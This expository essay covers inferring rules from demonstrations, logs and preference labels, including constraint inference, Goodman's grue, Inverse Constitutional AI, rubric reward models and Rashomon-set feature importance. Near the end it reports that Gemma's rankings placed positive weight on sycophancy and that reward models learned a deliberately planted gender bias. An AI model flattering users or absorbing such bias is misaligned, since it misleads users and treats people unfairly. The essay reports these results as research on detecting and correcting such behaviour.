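The factor of six depends on how the puzzle-setter chose the grids. Suppose the setter produces ten grids by renaming the numbers in one. Renaming doesn't affect the diagonal rule, so if the first grid satisfies it, all ten do. The formula would give the ten grids a combined weight of 6¹⁰, or about 60 million to one, but they provide no more evidence than the first grid alone, which is six to one.

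*The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a learner who hears that dogs and wolves both produce a substance called leptine. If someone drew the two at random from a list of leptine producers ("strong sampling"), the evidence favours "all 36 canines produce it" over "all 5,000 mammals produce it" by about 20,000 to one. If someone picked the two without regard to leptine and then tested them ("weak sampling"), both hypotheses predict the positive results equally well, so the evidence favours neither.

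People seem to respond to this difference. Hayes and colleagues told some of their 184 participants that the examples had been deliberately chosen to show the variety of living things with a property, and told the others that a student had opened a book at random pages. The participants then rated how likely it was that a whole category, such as all mammals, had the property. The average rating was 4.33 out of 7 for chosen examples and 5.23 for random ones, so people generalised less widely from chosen examples. But the first group was also told that the examples were meant to show variety, and someone who is trying to show variety and offers only rabbits, raccoons and squirrels strongly hints that the property is narrow. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* accordingly uses separate models for random draws and for examples that a teacher picks with the learner's beliefs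 in mind.

Even when examples are drawn at random, some sets narrow down the concept more than others. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) measured how many labelled examples it takes to single out a concept. Between 72% and 96% of the variation in that number came from which examples were drawn, and the rest came from differences between concepts.

A bank's log is a mixed case because customers decide which payments to attempt and the compliance desk removes the ones it blocks. The relevant size of a rule set is the share of attempted payments it allows. A rule that would block 1% of attempts raises the probability of each logged payment by a factor of only 1/0.99, so it takes 459 payments to overcome a 100-fold prior penalty. A rule against payments that customers never attempt gains no support, however many payments are logged. The calculation also requires an estimate of what customers would send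 if there were no rule.

### Constraints that rule out likely routes

In robotics, that estimate comes from assuming that the demonstrator's goal is known. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a demonstrator takes a permitted route ξ with probability proportional to e^R(ξ), where R(ξ) is the route's known reward. The demonstrator is most likely to take the routes with the highest reward, but sometimes takes a worse one. Forbidding a cell removes every route through it and makes the remaining routes more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the routes with the highest total probability without removing any demonstrated route.

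Scobee and Sastry give every constraint the same prior, so the prior does not penalize stricter rule sets. They point out that an unrestricted search would always forbid every combination of state and action missing from the demonstrations. Their program instead adds one small constraint at a time, such as a single cell or action, choosing whichever removes the most remaining probability. It stops when the next constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and recorded routes, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a single recorded route, this divergence is the natural logarithm of one over the route's predicted probability.

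Suppose each move on the 3×3 grid has a reward of −1 and routes have at most six moves. The program first forbids the bottom-middle cell, which leaves ten routes. The demonstrated route takes four moves, and the other nine wander or double back and take six. Each of these nine is e⁻² ≈ 0.135 times as probable as the demonstrated route, so the demonstrated route has a probability of 45%. Forbidding the top-middle cell removes four of the nine and raises this probability to 60%, a gain of 0.28 on the divergence measure. Forbidding a top corner next would gain only 0.08, so with a threshold of 0.1, which Scobee and Sastry use in their main examples, the program stops with two forbidden cells.

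The detour alone is no reason to forbid the top-middle cell. The program forbids it because its model of demonstrators includes occasional wandering, and this demonstrator did not wander into that cell.

Scobee and Sastry tested the program on a simulated 9×9 grid. With 100 demonstrations, it found real constraints on a cell, an action and a type of terrain. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that almost nobody heading for the bottom-right corner would make. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it could match the recorded behaviour closely even though many of its constraints were false.

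Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, and used walks without the obstacle to estimate the reward. The program found the obstacle but missed some of its cells, and it marked three cells of open floor as forbidden. They note that lowering the threshold to catch the missed cells could add more false constraints.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, measure size by how easily someone could satisfy a rule by accident. Let a be the share of n demonstrations that satisfy a rule, and r the probability that random actions would satisfy it. If a is at least r, the rule's score is

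exp( n × [ a ln(a/r) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − r)) ] )

When every demonstration satisfies the rule, a is 1 and the score becomes (1/r)ⁿ, which is the size principle again. Filling a Sudoku grid with random numbers gives the same factor of six for the diagonal rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that when one rule permits everything another does and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the narrower rule always scores at least as well.

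The formula can even favour a rule that the demonstrator broke. Suppose all ten demonstrations satisfy one rule, which random actions satisfy half the time, and nine of them satisfy a second rule, which random actions satisfy 1% of the time. The bracket comes to 0.69 for the first rule and 3.82 for the second. Favouring the second rule is helpful if the tenth demonstration was a mistake, but harmful if it was a legitimate exception.

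In their test, a simulated robot started with the rules that it had to reach a charging tile and avoid lava. Five demonstrations were meant to teach it that, after touching water, it had to dry off before recharging. The program searched 930 candidate rules in about 95 seconds and returned the correct one. Much of this success depended on the choice of candidates. A short grammar with four colours generated them all, and they did not include "follow one of these five paths". *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) extended the search to far larger classes of rules, but still used a small number of predefined conditions.

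### Short in which vocabulary?

A short list of conditions to build rules from helps because it determines which rules are easy to state, but a different list can reverse which of two rule sets is easier to state. Suppose a bank's records describe each payment as large or small and as foreign or domestic. Someone could also call a payment "matched" if it is either large and foreign or small and domestic, and "unmatched" otherwise. The table shows the same two rule sets in both vocabularies, with semicolons between rules.

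| What the rule set flags | Using "large" and "foreign" | Using "matched" and "foreign" |
|---|---|---|
| all large payments | large | matched and foreign; unmatched and domestic |
| large foreign and small domestic payments | large and foreign; small and domestic | matched |

Flagging large payments takes one condition with the words in the middle column and four with the words in the last column. The reverse is true of the alternative. If every payment in the log is foreign, the two rule sets fit it equally well but disagree about every domestic payment.

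In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman used colours to argue that how simple a rule looks depends on the vocabulary used to state it. He called something "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed before the date is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give different predictions about those first observed later. "Grue" looks more complicated because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman replied that this is only true if we start with "green" and "blue". For someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if observed before the date, green otherwise), "green" is the word whose definition needs a date.

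Kolmogorov complexity partly addresses the dependence of length on language. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. By the invariance theorem, switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes this length by at most a constant, because either language can include a translator for the other. Sterkenburg (2026) warns in *Solomonoff induction* that this constant is "not innocuous". It becomes negligible for very long data, but for one particular object, a suitable choice of languages can make the difference arbitrarily large. A list of four rules is a short object, so the choice of language can easily decide which list is shortest.

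More data might still settle the matter. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by combining every possible program, with more weight on shorter ones, and predictions based on different languages converge as the sequence grows. Neth (2022) objects in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that no computer can carry out the full method, and that the versions a computer can run do not always converge. Convergence also applies only to the sequence that actually arrives, so if the bank's log only ever contains foreign payments, it never tests the predictions about domestic ones.

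Goodman's own solution was to trust words with a record of successful use in past predictions, and "green" has a much longer record than "grue". W. V. Quine appealed instead to natural kinds, arguing that green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not. Both replies are reasonable for emeralds but less reliable for institutional rules, which often use artificial categories. A reporting limit of $10,000 until 30 June and $5,000 from 1 July is an ordinary regulation, yet it has much the same form as "grue".

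Goodman's puzzle is about which hypothesis the evidence supports, but in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised a deeper doubt about whether there is any fact for the hypothesis to get right. Suppose a woman who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 plus 57 and says 125. Her earlier answers fit "plus", but they fit "quus" equally well, where "quus" gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke's question is what makes it true that she meant "plus" all along.

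One reply is that she was always disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and that nobody has dispositions about numbers too long to read. He also thinks simplicity doesn't help, because we can only use it to choose between hypotheses once we know what would make one of them true. The solution he finds in Wittgenstein relies on shared practice, in which a community says that someone means "plus" if her answers agree with its own. David Lewis argued instead that addition is a more natural function than its rival, and that words refer to the more natural candidate unless something in their use prevents it.

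A compliance desk's shared practice is evidence of the rules it intends. An analyst can study how staff train newcomers, correct one another and explain their decisions. But if a new kind of payment appears and experienced staff disagree about whether the old rule covers it, there may be no fact about what the desk had intended.

### A rule or a mistake?

The methods above also assume that demonstrators follow the constraint and make at most random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop assumptions about competence in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In their model, a reward function R describes what a person wants. A planner p, which includes all the person's biases, turns R into a policy (what the person would do in every situation). The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to work out p and R. With no limits on the planner, any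 reward function fits, because some planner would turn it into that policy.

Simplicity is an obvious way to choose, but it favours the wrong pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three:

- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
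- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

Each of these pairs takes only a few lines of code once the policy is written down. Any other pair that fits must also contain enough information to produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter. A sensible account of the person is probably longer, since it has to specify each bias and its strength. This last step is argued but not proved. Armstrong and Mindermann also acknowledge that the result needs a "reasonable" programming language, because in some languages the sensible account would have the shortest code.

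They add that for any pair (p, R), the reversed pair (−p, −R) fits equally well and is about as complex. The reversed pair describes someone who wants the opposite and consistently fails to get it. Two pairs that are about as complex can still differ greatly in probability, because under a prior that halves with every extra bit, a ten-bit difference is a factor of 1,024. The three degenerate pairs are a more serious problem because they may be shorter than the intended pair.

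The argument carries over to constraints if the learner knows neither the demonstrator's goal nor how reliably the demonstrator obeys. Three similar explanations then fit any record of behaviour: the demonstrator has habits but no constraint, the demonstrator obeys perfectly and everything not done is forbidden, or the demonstrator keeps trying to break a constraint and always fails. Assuming that the demonstrator means to obey rules out the third. Knowing the goal and assuming the demonstrator is competent help separate habits from prohibitions. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and argue that a learner can't infer them from behaviour alone.

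Identifying the intended constraint requires separating rules from mistakes, but predicting which payments the desk will pass does not. If the desk passes a $15,000 payment late on a Friday, a reader can't tell from the log alone whether the rule has an exception or somebody was careless.

### What simplicity does guarantee

Learning theory gives a good reason to choose from a limited menu. Suppose a rule set is wrong about at least 5% of cases. The chance that it fits n random labelled cases perfectly is at most 0.95ⁿ. With N rule sets on the menu, the chance that any such bad one fits them all is at most

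N × 0.95ⁿ

It takes 158 cases to bring this below 1% for the 32 Sudoku rule sets, and 766 for the 2⁵⁰ rule sets that 50 candidate rules allow.

Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defends a preference for simplicity using guarantees for learners that choose the hypothesis with the fewest errors. A sequel on regularization, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), extends the defence to methods that trade fit against simplicity. Sterkenburg argues that a learner who wants performance on the data to be a reliable guide to performance on new cases has to accept some preference for simplicity. The argument does not assume anything about "the true or best hypothesis being simple" (Sterkenburg, quoted in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

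The bound depends on the number of candidate rule sets, not on how simple each one looks, so 32 bizarre rule sets would have the same guarantee as 32 simple ones. This helps with prediction but limits the bound's use for identifying the intended rules. The bound also needs labelled cases of both kinds, which a log of demonstrations doesn't have.

A rule that predicts well overall can also be wrong about a whole class of cases. If 1% of the bank's payments are domestic, "flag large payments" and "flag matched payments" disagree on that 1% and agree on the rest. If either is the true rule, the other is 99% accurate but wrong about every domestic payment.

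Description length has a good record in practice. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) uses it to select rule sets and calls it "one of the best off-the-shelf model selection methods". Shortness can also be direct evidence of intent when people wrote the constraint for other people to follow. A manager who expects clerks to remember a policy has a reason to keep it brief and will state it in words the clerks already use. An analyst with the bank's manual can measure a rule's length in those words, and a rule that is short by that measure is more likely to be the one the manager wrote.

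## Can the principles behind preference data be recovered?

The conditions in the rules so far, such as "the payment exceeds $10,000", pick out the same cases whoever applies them. Many human judgements are hard to put in such terms. For example, companies that train chatbots ask people which of two answers is better. Each record in this preference data contains a question, two AI-written answers and a label marking the one judged better. Developers use these records to train and rank chatbots, but the labels don't include the reasons for the choices. If someone prefers a long, correct answer to a short, wrong one, the choice fits both "prefer longer answers" and "prefer correct answers".

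A constitution is a short list of principles in ordinary language, such as "select the more polite answer". In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write the principles and a language model judges answers by them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses the process by starting with recorded preferences between answers and looking for a constitution that would lead a language model to make the same choices.

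### How Inverse Constitutional AI works

The aim is to find the constitution c that maximises

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with |c| ≤ n

p_o is the original choices, p_M(c) is the choices a language model M makes after reading the constitution c, and n is the maximum number of principles allowed. Agreement is the share of comparisons on which the two sets of choices match. Because the formula includes M, a constitution has no score until someone picks a model to apply it.

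The method has five steps:

1. Generate: a language model looks at one comparison at a time, with the preferred answer marked, and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
2. Cluster: the program groups principles that have similar meanings.
3. Sample: it picks one principle at random from each group and drops the rest.
4. Test: for each principle and each comparison, a language model states which answer the principle favours, or that the principle is not relevant.
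5. Filter: the program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect choices and keeps the top n.

The ranking in the last step can give very different principles the same score. In 100 comparisons, a vague principle that applies to 80 and is right about 44 of them scores 44 − 36 = 8. A precise one that applies to 10 and is right about 9 scores 9 − 1 = 8. The random pick in the third step is also a problem, because many proposals fit only the comparison they came from. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports this and instead picks the principle closest to the centre of each group.

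Findeis and colleagues themselves describe a constitution as a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data.

### Early tests with known principles

Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, for which they knew the correct principles. Each dataset had three principles and ten comparisons for each. In one dataset, the principles were to prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. In another, they were to prefer truthful, helpful and polite answers, and a third dataset reversed those labels. The constitutions often came close to the original principles. But each comparison illustrated only one principle, so the test shows little about data in which several considerations compete.

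Findeis and colleagues also used AlpacaEval, a set of human judgements about chatbot answers. The language model GPT-4o matched people's choices about as often without a constitution as with one, presumably because its training had already taught it similar preferences. When they reversed every label, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% with one. So a constitution can carry information about the labels. On ordinary data, though, a high score is weak evidence for the principles, since the model might have done as well without them.

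The reversed labels also gave an early sign that a constitution's effect depends on which model reads it. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same constitutions that had helped GPT-4o.

### One list of principles, several sets of decisions

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles. An annotator decides which answer, if either, each principle favours in each comparison. An executor combines these votes, or reads the whole constitution, and returns a final choice. The executor is easy to overlook because it is usually a language model that reads the constitution and replies "A" or "B".

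The experiments used three datasets: AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena (choices by members of the public) and PRISM (conversations that touch on social and ethical questions). Each dataset was tested with six language models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4-mini, for a total of 18 combinations. Each constitution had 30 principles, which the program chose so that their majority vote would match the training labels as often as possible.

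On new comparisons, a language-model judge given the constitution matched 64.5% of the labels on average. A majority vote of the constitution's principles matched 60.7%. The two methods agreed on only 73.4% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

The 3.8-point accuracy gap understates how much the executor matters. Each comparison has only two possible choices, so when the methods disagree, exactly one of them matches the label. The judge alone was therefore right on 15.2% of comparisons, and the majority vote alone on 11.4%. For more than a quarter of the comparisons, the constitution didn't settle which answer should win.

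Constitutions with similar accuracy can also differ in meaning. Clifford and colleagues compare two from PRISM, one produced with DeepSeek v3.1 and one with GPT-4o-mini. The first includes "Select the response that expresses understanding of the user's concern", and the second includes "Select the response that includes practical cashflow management advice". With each constitution's own model as the judge, the two matched 65.7% and 66.0% of the test labels.

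Clifford and colleagues picked this pair for its close scores, so it shows that such rivals exist but not how common they are. The judges' own preferences may also account for much of both scores. The main comparison didn't include a judge without a constitution, so the size of that contribution is unknown.

### When two principles conflict

Suppose a constitution has two principles: "select the answer that warns about risks" and "select the shorter answer". Annotators have labelled the first three of these comparisons.

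| Comparison | Answer that warns about risks | Shorter answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | same length | B |
| 3 | neither | A | A |
| 4 | B | A | none yet |

An executor that puts warnings first, one that puts brevity first, and a majority vote all reproduce the three labels. On the fourth comparison, the warnings-first executor picks B and the brevity-first executor picks A. The majority vote is a tie, which Clifford and colleagues break in favour of the answer listed first. They included every comparison in both orders to cancel out this effect. Adding more labels like the first three would not reveal which principle takes precedence.

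Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give a general test for such cases. A list of criteria supports a verdict only if every permitted way of weighting them favours the same answer. In the fourth comparison, let warnings have weight w and brevity weight 1 − w. A's lead over B is then

(1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w

This is positive if w is below ½ and negative if w is above ½. The constitution gives no weights, so it supports neither answer.

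Language models often pick a winner between answers with conflicting strengths, even when the instructions don't say how to trade the criteria off. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol 200 pairs of such answers, each in both orders. Without a rule for the trade-off, the model named a winner in 176 of 400 trials, and in 119 of those it stated no assumption that would justify the choice. When they added a rule to name a winner only if one answer was better on some criterion and worse on none, the model named no winner in any of the 400 trials. For a capable model, writing down the missing rule can fix this part of the problem.

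### Words without a fixed extension

In a formal rule list, the order of the rules determines which one takes precedence, and a constitution could order its principles the same way. The wording of a principle raises a separate problem, because a condition such as "the answer is more polite" covers different cases for different readers, unlike "the payment exceeds $10,000", which covers a fixed set of cases.

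Each formal rule set permits a definite set of cases, so a membership query, which asks whether a given case is permitted, can distinguish any two that are not equivalent. A constitution permits a definite set of cases only once someone has chosen a reader to interpret it, and two constitutions might be equivalent for one language model but not for another. The Rashomon set therefore has to contain pairs of a constitution and a reader, because loss cannot be computed for a constitution alone. *ExecRubrics* (2026) similarly argues that the meaning of a list of grading criteria depends on the judge model.

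Clifford and colleagues measured this dependence by having all six models apply the same sample of principles. When two models agreed that a principle was relevant, they favoured the same answer 72.2% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0%, but its tables assign that figure to the refined principles described below.) When a single model applied the same principles twice, it agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, even with its randomness setting at zero.

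Most of the instability therefore comes from within each model. Disagreement is about 20% when the same model repeats the task and 28% when a different model does it. Much of the increase comes from GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, which agreed with the others only 65% to 67% of the time. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed 79.9% of the time, close to the figure for one model repeated. The instructions may also have added noise by telling the annotator to "be decisive" and pick an answer even when uncertain. Better models may well interpret principles more alike, but a single model would still give different answers when repeated.

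People also apply the same criteria differently. In a dataset called MultiPref, four people rated each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and then gave an overall verdict. Pan and colleagues used their explicit rule to predict one person's verdict from these ratings. On 2,707 comparisons, the same rule picked the wrong winner 0.6% of the time with that person's own ratings and 28.8% of the time with the average ratings of the other three people. The 0.6% may be misleadingly low, since people may adjust their separate ratings to fit their overall verdict, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of the disagreement.

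This also limits what an explicit rule can do. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol the same rule for 23 MultiPref pairs in which all four people saw the same conflict between criteria. The model still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid replies. Each time, it had followed the rule but rated the answers differently from the people.

### What accuracy in the mid-sixties shows

A score of 65% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the constitution and judge together capture something about the labels, but they still get more than a third of them wrong. Accuracy alone is not enough to explain these errors. If annotators follow one rule but accidentally mislabel 35% of comparisons, even the true rule will score 65%. But if the annotators make no mistakes, a constitution with the same score has missed whatever decides the remaining labels.

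Some of the principles probably fit the training data by coincidence. In the constitution that DeepSeek v3.1 produced for AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to 0.4% of the training comparisons, or about two out of 520, and the median accuracy was 100%. On new comparisons, the median accuracy fell to about 60%. Across all 18 combinations, the accuracy of majority vote fell from 69.5% on the training data to 60.7% on new data.

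Pooling labels from many people creates another difficulty. Suppose half the annotators always prefer detailed answers and half always prefer brief ones. Every annotator cares about length, but "prefer detail" and "prefer brevity" are each right only 50% of the time, so the filter drops both, and the remaining constitution might not describe any annotator's preferences.

Despite these problems, an analyst can still report that a named judge matched 65% of new labels when it used this constitution, and that answers with certain features tended to win. These findings can be enough to spot a troubling pattern, such as a preference for confident answers over correct ones. They don't show that annotators hold the listed principles as values or would endorse them.

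Asking people whether the principles look right may not identify the real ones either. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared principles from Inverse Constitutional AI with principles based on the reasons people gave for their choices. When participants rated the principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either kind.

### Do refinement and decision trees help?

Clifford and colleagues also tested a refined method, ICAI+. It tries each proposed principle on a small sample, discards those that rarely apply or are often wrong, and rewrites middling ones using examples where they fail. The original method produced principles such as "use bullet points for clarity", while a typical ICAI+ principle calls for correct and complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy".

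The table shows average accuracy on new comparisons. Priority vote follows whichever relevant principle was most accurate in training, and boosted trees combine many small decision trees.

| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Boosted trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |
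| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Refinement nearly closed the accuracy gap between the judge and the majority vote, so an auditor can use a visible voting rule with little loss of accuracy. Agreement between the two rose from 73.4% to 78.4%, but they still disagreed on more than one comparison in five despite being almost equally accurate.

The "unless" clauses make the refined principles easier to combine because they state which principle takes precedence in some conflicts. But a reader still has to decide what counts as "excessive", and the refined principles are no easier to interpret consistently. Agreement between models about which answer a principle favours rose only from 72.2% to 73.0%, and agreement about whether a principle applies fell from 82.8% to 80.9%.

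A decision tree fully specifies precedence, since it fixes which principle to check first and what to do next. Its accuracy is low partly because a tree small enough to read cannot reproduce a majority vote of many principles. Clifford and colleagues prove that a majority vote of d principles, where d is odd, requires a tree with at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. A priority vote of 30 principles requires only 61 endpoints. Small trees therefore tend to resemble priority votes, and with refined principles the two agreed on 95.5% of comparisons.

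Even a perfectly readable decision tree would settle only which principles take precedence, not what they mean. Its inputs are a language model's judgments about which answer is clearer or more accurate, and another model could judge the same pair differently and so follow a different branch. Replacing "concise" with "under 100 words" would also settle what that principle means, but the annotators may have meant something else.

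### Rubric-based reward models

A reward model scores answers so that a chatbot can learn to produce better ones. A rubric is a set of grading criteria, and Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual way to turn one into a reward:

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ × s(cₖ, x, y)

Here x is the question, y the answer, s the judge's score for y on criterion cₖ, and wₖ the weight of that criterion. The weights settle trade-offs that a plain constitution leaves open, but the scores still depend on the judge. Rubrics, too, are often evaluated by how well they fit the labels. *OpenRubrics* (2025), for example, keeps a rubric only if a model that uses it reproduces the human labels, but many different rubrics could pass this test.

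Tests with known features are more informative. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) reports a test on 200 job application letters built with planted differences in features such as years of experience and school prestige. A language model compared the letters in pairs and named the features on which they differed. A statistical model then combined the comparisons and corrected for biases such as favouring the first letter. This method recovered all 16 target features, while a language model asked to read the whole collection missed some and merged others. The experiment shows that a program can find which features vary, but it didn't test whether a program can recover a hidden hiring rule, because the data contained none.

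A language model has more trouble guessing criteria from the question alone. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 difficult comparisons and had experts write a rubric for each question. Machine-written rubrics contained between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria. Gemini 3 Flash picked the human-preferred answer 58% of the time with its own rubrics and 85% of the time with the experts' rubrics. The experts wrote separate criteria for each question, so part of the trouble with constitutions may be that one list has to cover every question. Some errors persisted even with the right rubric. In one case, the judge treated essential requirements as points to add up and chose the answer that met four out of five.

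In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested whether known principles can be recovered from preference labels generated from them. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, and kept 89 for their experiments. Three smaller models then ranked answers using the constitution as guidance, and the researchers used a linear model to estimate how much weight each criterion had in the rankings.

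The constitution discourages sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The estimated weight on sycophancy was negative for GPT-OSS, near zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma. Anyone reconstructing the constitution from Gemma's rankings would get this principle backwards. Gemma may really have favoured flattering answers, or the positive weight may be a side effect of overlap with other criteria. Gaebler and colleagues could still correct the problem because the weight was visible, and models trained with a penalty on sycophancy were less swayed by users' opinions.

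They also planted a bias by changing some labels to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the chatbots they trained. Rubric-based ones mostly did not, because the rubric had a criterion for whether people were treated differently by gender but none for which gender benefited. This helps in training but is a drawback for anyone trying to find out what shaped the labels, because the rubric could not express the planted rule even though it was in the data.

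## What can an explanation claim when many rule sets fit?

Gaebler and colleagues knew which bias had shaped their labels because they had planted it. An analyst who explains a model fitted to an ordinary log has no such knowledge. Suppose a bank's software has learned the rule "if the payment is large and the customer opened the account online, flag the payment". Someone could use this rule to support three different claims:

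- about the model: the software flagged this payment because it was large and the customer had opened the account online
- about the data: every rule set that fits the log equally well uses payment size
- about the process: the compliance desk cares how customers open their accounts

Reading the rule is enough to establish the claim about the model. The claim about the data requires comparing the rule with the other rule sets that fit, and the claim about the process may require evidence that isn't in the log.

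### An accurate rule set that is wrong about the desk

Suppose the desk's actual policy is to flag large payments from new accounts. Suppose also that, as in an earlier example, customers opened all the new accounts in the log online and all the old ones at a branch.

| Number of payments | Size | Account | Opened | Desk's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | large | new | online | flag |
| 25 | large | old | branch | pass |
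| 25 | small | new | online | pass |
| 25 | small | old | branch | pass |

"Large and new" and "large and online" both reproduce all 100 decisions. If the software uses "large and online", the claim that payments are flagged partly because of how the customer opened the account is true of the software but false of the desk. The desk would flag a large payment from a new account opened at a branch, but the software would pass it.

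The two features don't have to match perfectly. In one of Parikh's examples, two predictors have a correlation of about 0.99, and a model can rely on either one, or on a mixture, with almost the same error. Parikh also describes real data from FICO on whether people repay a line of credit. Boosted trees rely on an external risk score, and shuffling it raises their loss by 18%. Logistic regression instead relies on how much of their available credit people are using, and shuffling that feature raises its loss by 23%.

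### The lowest and highest importance of a feature

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed a way to check the claim about the data in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018). They start with model reliance, which measures how much one model f depends on feature j. In its subtractive form, this is

MR(f, j) = error of f after shuffling feature j − ordinary error of f

Shuffling gives each record the value of feature j from a randomly drawn record. Model class reliance is then the range of this number over the Rashomon set R:

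MCR(j) = [ min MR(f, j), max MR(f, j) ] over all f in R

Shuffling account age gives each payment an even chance of counting as new. Under the rule set "large and new", on average, half of the 25 payments that the desk flagged now pass, and half of the 25 large payments from old accounts are now flagged. Mistakes rise from zero to 25 in 100, so this rule set's model reliance on account age is 25 points. The rule set "large and online" does not use account age, so its reliance on age is zero.

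If rules can't contain the word "not", exactly four distinct constraints fit the log perfectly. The table gives each constraint's reliance on each feature in percentage points.

| Rule set | Account age | How opened | Payment size |
|---|---|---|---|
| large and new | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| large and online | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| large, new and online | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| large and new; large and online | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
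| **Model class reliance** | **0 to 25** | **0 to 25** | **25 to 25** |

Every rule set that fits depends equally on payment size, so the data support the claim that size is needed. They don't support the same claim about account age, although age is part of the desk's policy.

Every rule set needs at least one of two features, age or how the customer opened the account. Looking at one feature at a time also hides this requirement, because the range for each starts at zero.

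No model in the Rashomon set relies on the feature less than the range's minimum or more than its maximum. If the real process is in the set, its reliance on the feature, measured on these data, must also fall within the range. This holds only if the search is complete and the model class can express the real process. Programs that list good decision trees usually need yes-or-no features, for example, so the analyst has to choose cut-offs such as $10,000 in advance. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) lists good trees without fixing the cut-offs first, and shows that a coarse set of cut-offs can miss many good trees and important features.

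### Resampling the data

A range can also change greatly with small changes in the data. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 random resamples of 124 records each, with repeats allowed, from one artificial dataset of 124 records. The number of good models varied from ten to more than 10,000 across resamples. For one feature, the range of importance was −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would conclude from the first resample that good models can ignore the feature, but from the second that they all need it.

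The Rashomon Importance Distribution (RID) averages over resamples instead of relying on one dataset. For feature j and any level of importance k,

RID(j, k) = average over resamples of [ good models with importance at most k ÷ all good models ]

Suppose the bank's log gains one more payment, a large one from a new account opened at a branch, and the desk flags it. Only "large and new" and "large and new; large and online" still fit perfectly. Both rely on account age, so model class reliance now suggests that age is essential. But this result depends on a single payment, which about 37% of resamples will omit. In those resamples, all four rule sets fit, and three of them rely on age. Averaged across resamples, the share of good rule sets that rely on age is therefore 0.63 + 0.37 × 3/4, or about 91%.

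Like the raw counts discussed earlier, this percentage depends on how many wordings of each constraint are among the candidates. Adding "large and online; large, new and online", a longer way to write "large and online", would lower the percentage to 85% but leave model class reliance unchanged.

Donnelly and colleagues prove two results about RID. The first is that with at least ln(2/δ) / (2t²) resamples, the estimate is within t of the value that unlimited resampling would give, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this takes 738 resamples. The result bounds the error from limited resampling, but it does not show whether the original records were typical.

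The second result connects RID to the real process, but only under the strong assumption that if the good models are close to the real process in loss, they are also close to it in importance. Donnelly and colleagues argue that this is realistic for several model classes, including linear models. The assumption fails for the bank's original log, where all four rule sets have the same loss as the desk's policy but their reliance on account age ranges from 0 to 25 points. RID is therefore least informative about the process when features are close substitutes, which is when analysts most need help.

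In simulations where the real process was known, the RID ranges contained a feature's true importance 95% of the time. Each of the other methods tested almost always missed it for at least one feature.

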